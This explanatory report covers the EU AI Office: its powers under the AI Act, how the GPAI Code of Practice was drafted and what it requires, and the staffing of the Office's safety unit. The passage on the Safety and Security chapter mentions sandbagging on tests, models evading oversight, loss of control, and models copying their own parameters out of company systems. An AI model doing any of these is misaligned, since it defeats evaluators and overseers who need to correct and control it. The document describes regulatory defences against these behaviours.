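# Brussels, the EU AI Office and the AI safety field

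## What is the EU AI Office, and where does it sit in Brussels?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It began work in Brussels in June 2024. Its main legal task is to help enforce the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate the companies that make these models and seek fines against them. A community of specialists from the AI safety field, which studies how advanced AI could do severe harm and how to prevent it, has grown around the Office. Some work inside it, some advise it, and others try to influence it from think tanks and campaign groups.

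### The Commission, the Parliament and the Council

Most EU laws pass through three institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and checks that governments and companies comply with those in force. The European Parliament, which voters in the 27 member states elect every five years, debates and amends the proposals. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the national governments, does the same. A law normally needs the consent of both the Parliament and the Council.

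The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, took this path. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, as the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026) records. The Council announced its final approval on 29 June, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

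The AI Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the European Commission's department for digital technologies. It therefore has less independence than an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency, which has its own management board. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the Office subject to DG CNECT's annual management plan. Under the AI Act's definitions, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff investigate, but the Commission decides whether to fine a model provider, and it must also consider trade relations with the United States and the growth of Europe's own AI industry.

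### Two sets of rules in one law

The AI Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications.

Most of the law's requirements for AI systems depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. "High-risk" uses are legal under certain conditions. They include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components in transport networks. Providers of high-risk systems must have risk-management and quality-management systems and address problems such as bias and poor accuracy. National authorities supervise most of these high-risk systems.

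The rules for models apply regardless of how a model is eventually used. The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its maker releases it, and can be built into a variety of other products. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, questions and answers from early 2025, the European Commission promised more guidance on where the boundary lies. Under that guidance, published in summer 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

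Any company that puts a GPAI model on the EU market must follow these rules, wherever it is based. It must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

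"Systemic risk" is the concept that matters most to the safety field. The legal definition, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, has several parts:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
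- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of firms and products that build on a model.

This means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

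Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. It is less clear how far these duties apply during development, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market but also requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from development. The Commission resolved this in its questions and answers, where it said it expected talks with providers to start early in the development phase.

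### What 10^25 operations measures

The Act uses the amount of arithmetic in a model's training as a first sign of how capable the model is. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers. Computers do this through additions and multiplications known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 (1 followed by 25 zeros) of these operations in total. That many operations would take about 317 years on a chip that performed a million billion a second, or about twelve days on ten thousand such chips. In early 2025 the Commission put the cost of a training run of this size at tens of millions of euros, based on an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI.

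This test is practical because no one has to agree first on how dangerous a model is. A company has to reserve its computing power in advance, so it knows the figure before training ends, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. But the number of operations is only loosely related to danger. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation, and a smaller model can still do large-scale harm if enough people use it or if developers connect it to powerful tools.

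The Act addresses both problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that it can adopt without repeating the full legislative process.

### Inside the Office

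The Commission's decision to set up the Office took effect on 21 February 2024, before the AI Act had become law, so that preparations could start while Parliament and the Council completed the Act. The Commission created the Office by restructuring an existing part of DG CNECT, the former Department A, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported in May. Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became its head. The Office began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

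It started with five units and now has six. Regulation and Compliance contributes to investigations and sanctions. AI Safety, or Unit A3, looks for systemic risks in models and for ways to reduce them. The other four have little to do with policing companies:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, which encourages businesses to take up AI
- AI for Societal Good, which works on applications such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis
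- AI in Health and Life Science

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, put the Office's total staff at 145, with about half in the compliance and safety units. The staff is split this way because the founding decision requires the Office to support European competitiveness as well as enforce the law, so it is only partly a safety institute.

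Two advisers work outside the units. One covers international affairs, and the other, the lead scientific adviser, guides the Office's work on general-purpose models. Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control, took the scientific post in summer 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification is the study of how to establish, often by mathematical proof, that a system meets its specification.

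### What the Office can do to a company

A case against a GPAI provider can start with a request for documents or information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to request access through an API, the interface that lets other software send queries to a model, or by further technical means, including source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to carry out the evaluation.

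Under *Article 93* (same European Commission edition), the Commission may then ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to mitigate a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments at that stage, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

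*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, intentionally or through negligence, and for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The provider has the right to respond before the decision, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

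Press accounts sometimes give a higher figure. For example, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* said the Office could levy fines of up to 7% of turnover. The 7% ceiling, with its alternative of €35 million, applies to the prohibited practices, as the penalty table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. The limit for the GPAI duties is 3%.

The European Commission would rather not begin with penalties. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where those talks are not enough. The Office soon used the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

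### The timetable, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and the Office could only talk to companies about them. Under the original timetable, which Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* preserves, most of the high-risk rules would have started on the same day as GPAI enforcement, 2 August 2026, and the rest a year later. The Digital Omnibus, whose official text is the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the GPAI enforcement date but moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

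| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the GPAI duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
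| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. Industry had also lobbied for relief. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, lightened other duties too. Companies must now support the AI literacy of their staff, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. Machinery is now covered largely by its own sectoral law rather than by the Act.

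None of this postponed the GPAI rules, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office more work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), published by the law firm, lists the Office's larger enforcement role among the eight main changes. The Office already had a role in supervising AI systems whose maker had also developed the underlying model. Its exclusive authority now extends, with some exceptions, to cases where one company made the system and another in the same corporate group made the model. It also covers AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that enforces product safety rules. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union added that the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise.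 The preamble does not set a binding staff number, and the funding depends on the EU budget.

### Why the Office attracted safety specialists

For people who worked on the dangers of advanced AI, the Office offered a chance to work on binding law for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours includes it on a job board of places that could help artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, "go well". Its entry, *European Union, AI Office*, is recruitment copy aimed at this audience, and describes the GPAI rules as the world's first binding legal framework for frontier AI safety and security. In June 2024 the Office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Petropoulos and Reddel, at a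 Brussels think tank, argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the adviser would strongly influence hiring and operations. The Act required providers to evaluate their models and mitigate systemic risks, but it left the detail to a Code of Practice that nobody had written yet. The Office also had to develop its own tools and benchmarks for testing models. Safety researchers had already spent years on these problems, and the Office needed answers by a legal deadline.

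## How did the Code of Practice bring safety researchers into EU rule-making?

The AI Act gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force, to have a Code of Practice ready. The Code is a voluntary document that tells makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models how they can meet their duties under the Act. The Act allowed the Office to invite these companies to help write it, with civil society, academics and independent experts in a supporting role. The Office instead had independent experts write the text, and the companies commented on it alongside other participants and in some separate meetings. Most of the experts it chose for the chapter on systemic risk came from AI safety or AI governance research.

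### The call, and how many people answered it

The Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and accepted applications until 25 August. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different groups. Model providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society organisations needed a presence in the EU and a legitimate interest, and had to represent a wider group of stakeholders. Academics, independent experts and organisations with relevant expertise only had to prove their expertise, for example through publications or research projects, and could work anywhere in the world.

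The eligibility rules suited the AI safety field, much of which is in Britain and the United States. A researcher in Oxford or Berkeley could qualify by having published a few papers, while a campaign group needed a European office. All organisations also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of bodies that try to influence its institutions.

A public consultation ran alongside the call and provided the material for the first draft. It received 427 submissions by the time it closed in September, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Officials usually rounded this to "almost 430".

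The number of participants is uncertain. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to take part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024). The Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September. But when the Office closed the process in July 2025, it thanked more than 1,400 stakeholders in a message that the picture-industry association CEPIC published in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

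These figures probably measure different things. The lower one counts applicants and attendees at the start, while the higher one counts everyone the Office regarded as "involved" over the whole process, which could include late joiners, government observers and guests at extra workshops. The Commission itself used the figures loosely, and its March 2025 process page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has both "nearly 1000" and "more than 1000 participants". About 1,000 participants and 430 consultation responses also add up to roughly 1,400, but that may be a coincidence, since many organisations must have done both. The Office did not break down the total in its message. About 1,000 is the safer figure for the size of the forum that discussed the drafts.

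Not all the participants were active. The first draft attracted 354 written submissions, roughly one for every three participants. The Office counted more than 1,600 submissions across all three drafts.

### The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs

The Office set up four working groups for the participants, whom it called the Plenary, and they could join as many as they liked. The first group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt only with systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally.

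Thirteen people led the groups. IEU Monitoring (2024) republished the Commission's announcement of their names and posts:

| Working group | Name | Post in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (co-chair) | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Alexander Peukert (co-chair) | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Rishi Bommasani | Society lead, Center for Research on Foundation Models, Stanford |
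| 1. Transparency and copyright | Céline Castets-Renard | Law professor, University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (chair) | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| 2. Risk assessment | Marta Ziosi | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| 2. Risk assessment | Alexander Zacherl | Independent systems designer |
| 3. Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila |
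| 3. Technical mitigation | Daniel Privitera | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin |
| 3. Technical mitigation | Nitarshan Rajkumar | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge |
| 4. Internal governance | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Fellow, Stanford's Cyber Policy Center |
| 4. Internal governance | Markus Anderljung | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security |
| 4. Internal governance | Anka Reuel | PhD candidate, Stanford University |

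Seven of the nine people who led the systemic-risk groups had a clear background in AI safety or the governance of frontier models. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and Zacherl had helped build its technical research team. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and Privitera was its lead writer. Ziosi worked on standards for frontier AI and Reuel on technical AI governance. Anderljung researched AI regulation and the governance of computing power, and had been deputy director of GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

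Samwald is a borderline case because his official biography focused on AI in science and medicine but included an interest in making such systems safe and reliable. Schaake had been a Member of the European Parliament for ten years and then wrote about the power of technology companies. In the first group, Bommasani studied the societal impact of general-purpose models, and Oliver sat on the expert advisory panel of the report that Bengio chaired. Peukert and Castets-Renard were lawyers.

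### What the chairs decided and what the Commission kept

The chairs' main power was over the wording. Under the call, they had to synthesise the submissions, moderate the discussions and write the drafts. Participants were asked to look for common ground, and the call provided for no vote, so when a company and a safety researcher wanted opposite things, the chairs chose between them or wrote a compromise. The chairs were unpaid and could have no financial interest that might affect their independence.

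The Commission controlled most of the process around the text. The AI Office appointed the chairs, decided who was eligible to take part and gave legal advice. The second working group developed its list of systemic risks from the Office's proposal. The Office kept responsibility for the template that companies use to summarise their training data and, later, for the guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. Once the Code was finished, the Office and the AI Board would judge whether it was adequate. The Commission could then give it general validity across the EU, or write common rules itself if the Code fell short.

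On the day the Code was published, the nine systemic-risk chairs and vice-chairs said in a statement that they had drafted their chapter for about five to 15 companies, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. The statement appears on *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), a page hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. But the number of companies covered depends on the threshold of 10^25 training operations, which only the Commission can change. The nine warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years. Demanding procedures written for a handful of frontier developers would then apply to many firms that are nowhere near the frontier.

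They also asked for three things they had no authority to decide themselves: regular reviews of the chapter (every two years, for example), a reporting channel for whistleblowers, and far more technical staff at the Office.

### Taking part from outside

Each round worked in much the same way. Participants received the draft and could comment in writing, with two weeks to do so in the first round, almost four in the second and just under three in the third. The form for the first draft, the European Commission's *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), covered the text measure by measure and included an opinion rating. The working groups then met online. At the November 2024 meetings, the chairs invited a "balanced set" of participants to speak and the rest could ask questions, according to the Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code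 of Practice published* (2024). The chairs also questioned participants through interactive polls, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

Written comments were therefore the most dependable way for a specialist organisation to contribute, and they favoured groups that already had detailed proposals. Partnership on AI, for example, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts, drawing on guidance for model developers that it had already published. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the final Code reflected most of the organisation's recommendations. This is its own assessment, and some of those recommendations may have been popular anyway.

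METR, a US non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published a sample of the safety framework that the Code requires from companies (METR, 2025). It had based an earlier version on the chairs' third draft, before the Code was final.

In every round, the chairs and vice-chairs held workshops for model companies alone, in addition to the working groups. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the companies had their own workshops because the Code was addressed to them. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before anyone outside saw a draft, and the Commission's timetable had reached the fourth by late March 2025. The Office promised to share minutes with the whole Plenary.

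Other participants could read in the minutes what the companies had argued but could not answer on the spot, and critics called the arrangement privileged access. For the third round, the chairs planned more workshops with civil society and with firms that build products on GPAI models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

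### Three drafts and a missed deadline

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. It was deliberately short on detail, and the chairs included open questions to guide the comments. Comments closed on 28 November, and the second draft followed three weeks later, on 19 December. In its opening statement, the chairs admitted that they had not had time to address everything and warned participants not to infer anything from passages left unchanged.

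The December draft also contained sample performance indicators, which would have given the Office something concrete to check, such as whether outside testers received access to a model within 30 days of asking. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but appeared on 11 March, without the indicators. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version.

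The second draft was longer than the first, but the chairs then made the text more compact. The second draft had 19 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, the third had 16 and the final version has ten. Part of that drop came from moving material rather than cutting it. External assessment, for instance, was a separate commitment in December and ended up partly in an appendix.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the 2 May deadline and 23 days before the GPAI duties began to apply. It confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool only on 1 August, the day before the duties began, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

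### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

Of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright apply to all GPAI providers, while Safety and Security applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. The nine people who led the systemic-risk groups all stayed to the end and are named as its authors. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that together form a procedure.

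A company begins by writing a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess risks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

For each model, the company then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
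- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Those rights were not on the compulsory list in the third draft either, and the digital-rights group CDT protested their omission in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

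Companies then evaluate the model. Testers have to draw out the model's full capabilities, with at least the skill and tools a realistic attacker would have, and guard against "sandbagging", where a model underperforms because it has detected a test. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Companies combine the results with other evidence, such as incident data and forecasts, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

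The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers that it has defined itself, mostly by what a model can do. It includes a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is too high, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This is the chapter's strictest rule, and its weakness is that the company sets the limit. The AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, but the chapter contains no common threshold for all developers.

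Safeguards against misuse might include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask for, or releasing the model in stages. The security requirements are more specific. At a minimum, companies must protect unreleased models against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum excludes state intelligence services, but a company must also plan for any other attackers it expects. Insiders include AI models, which might copy their own parameters out of the company's systems.

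All of this goes into a model report, which the company must send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The Office does not approve models in advance. Companies must also assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level up to the board, and publish summaries of their frameworks and reports when necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

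Serious incidents have deadlines of their own, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

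Much of the chapter's vocabulary comes from AI safety research. Samwald and colleagues refer to sandbagging, "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them) and models' attempts to evade oversight. The drafters used these terms in their own research, so the vocabulary does not by itself prove that the consultation worked.

The requirement that companies evaluate their models with methods that are at least "state of the art" may matter more over time. The chapter defines this as the forefront of research, beyond what the industry already accepts as best practice. If researchers develop a better test for deception, signatories may have to adopt it without any change to the Code.

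### External evaluation from the first draft to the last

It is easier to judge whether the safety field's input changed the text by looking at one disputed provision, on independent testing. Safety researchers had long wanted outside experts to test frontier models before release, because a company that tests its own models has reasons to be lenient.

The chairs' first proposal, in November 2024, was demanding. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed that signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that the Act did not provide for such external audits. The proposal had no exemptions, but it left "sufficient" undefined, and the chairs asked participants who should count as an appropriate evaluator when the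 industry was so immature.

The drafters narrowed the requirement for outside assessors in December. A company could do without them if it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. A company that looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none could rely on its own staff and explain why.

In a note attached to the draft, the chairs explained that they had added the conditions to address model companies' concerns. The companies had objected that there were too few evaluators, that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that compulsory testing might turn into a system of prior approval. The chairs also stressed that companies remained free to disagree with an assessor's recommendations. Other participants had insisted on mandatory testing before release. As a concession to them, the chairs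 included criteria for who was qualified to be an assessor and a "safe harbour" to protect researchers who test a model after release. Few respondents had objected to testing after release.

Opinions on the third draft's provisions for external assessment diverged. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from independent assessment, though it found the draft as a whole much weaker than the first. The German think tank cep warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the chairs had severely restricted external audits. Both can be right if cep was comparing the third draft with the first and the Ada Lovelace Institute was comparing it with the second. techUK, a trade association, read the draft as obliging companies to use external experts, and some industry bodies still called the provision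 burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025).

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues require companies to get external evaluations, with two exceptions. One applies when a company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

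The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company has to show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no other known feature that would make it more dangerous. It must also know the earlier model well enough to compare the two, so in practice the earlier model is usually its own. Having a strong internal team is not grounds for an exemption. A developer can use this exemption for a smaller version of an existing product, but hardly for a new flagship model.

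The provision also became narrower. The first draft had mentioned the AI Office as a possible tester and outside reviews of a company's whole safety framework; the final duty covers evaluations of the model by independent evaluators. But researchers gained firmer rights after a model's release than in the December draft. Companies must give an adequate number of researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them. Companies can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, whereas the December draft had suggested a 60-day notice period. Models that are similarly safe or safer are again exempt.

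The companies' influence is easier to document than the researchers'. The chairs said in writing which changes in the second draft responded to the companies' concerns, but the final text has no such notes and does not link the stricter default to any particular submission. The external evaluation requirement stayed in the Code through eight months of objections and was stronger at the end than it had been in December. The most plausible explanation is that safety researchers had more influence as chairs than as commenters, and that supportive comments from outside made the provision easier to defend. Partnership on AI welcomed the requirement but asked for more detail on how external evaluations should work.

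### Who signed

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, by Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By 1 August eight little-known names, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had gone and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined, which left 21. The Commission gave no reason on the page. The count was the same in September 2026, the latest available, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

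- **Whole Code (21):** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta
- **Safety and Security chapter only (1):** xAI, which must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules

The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's effect on safety, because many of them do not make models with systemic risk, and the chapter on systemic risk places no practical demands on them. The signatures that matter are those of the frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models the chairs had given as examples of the most advanced on the EU market, signed the full Code, while xAI signed only the chapter that deals with catastrophic harm.

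Meta refused to sign the Code. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration also attacked it and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. No Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list of signatories. The AI Office has no agreed procedure to check non-signatories against, so it has to assess whatever evidence they offer of compliance with the Act.

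## Who works in the AI Office's safety unit, and why was it slow to fill?

The AI Office's safety unit, Unit A3, does much of the work of checking that evidence. It had about 40 staff in autumn 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds and a few from well-known AI safety organisations. The unit had no head for its first 18 months, and the Office had no lead scientific adviser for about two years. Slow procedures and the EU citizenship requirement explain these delays better than low pay, which critics often blame. The unit is small because the Commission planned for only about 140 people in the whole Office, not because of the delays.

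### The headcount

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the Office would have more than 140 staff. This was a target, though the Law Society Gazette took it to mean 140 people on the opening day, 16 June. Sixty of the 140 already worked for the Commission, which hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act.

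Later staff counts come from politicians and journalists as well as the Commission. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave an early one in his opinion article *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* gave another in May 2025. The most authoritative is a written answer to the Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and a New York Times article that Uuk summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) give counts for the safety unit alone.

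| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | no figure | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | no figure | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | no figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | no figure | 36 | Stan |
| September 2026 | no figure | about 40 | New York Times, in Uuk |

Between December 2024 and June 2026 the Office grew by about three people a month, more slowly than it had intended. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported, it still planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. The European Commission's web page on the Office says "more than 125", but Virkkunen's answer gives a newer figure.

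The three figures for the safety unit differ slightly. Around 1 August 2026 the safety and compliance units together had 71 staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The compliance unit therefore had 35 staff if the safety unit had 36, or 30 or fewer if Virkkunen's "over 40" still held. Either is possible, and none of the sources explains who was counted. Virkkunen may have included people whom other counts leave out, such as trainees or national officials on loan, or a few staff may have left between June and July. "About 40" is a reasonable figure to use.

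Stan used the figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates frontier models. By September, an article on a Czech website, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), was using it for the whole team enforcing the AI Act at European level. That count leaves out the compliance unit, so 71 is the better figure for the number of people working on enforcement.

### Who the staff are

Transformer named three people who had joined the safety unit by autumn 2025. Jan Brauner, its first staff member, was a researcher at the University of Oxford and at RAND, an American research organisation. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Simon Möller came from Google.

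These hires show that the Office could attract people with experience at a leading university, a government testing body and a large AI company. They may not be typical of the unit, because Transformer chose them as examples of top technical talent. The Office had also recruited 27 "technology specialists" through two rounds opened in March and July 2024, but Transformer did not say how many had worked on AI safety before.

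The best description of the whole unit comes from Virkkunen, who told the Parliament that most of its staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Pisonero Hernández. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. He asked after the news about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, so Virkkunen had good reason to emphasise cybersecurity.

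Even so, a unit with many security specialists would suit part of the job, because they can judge whether a company protects its models against theft and whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Cybersecurity experience is less directly useful for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether people could lose control of it.

The Office was looking for a wider mix of people in its next round of hiring. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applications to the safety and compliance units, lists ten kinds of technology specialist. One is "AI Safety Specialists", who have skills in testing models, making them behave as intended, and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Another group specialises in particular dangers, including loss of control and chemical or biological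 weapons. The rest include social scientists, forecasters, auditors, and experts on AI chips and their infrastructure. People from the AI safety field could fit several of these descriptions, but the Office was also recruiting from outside it.

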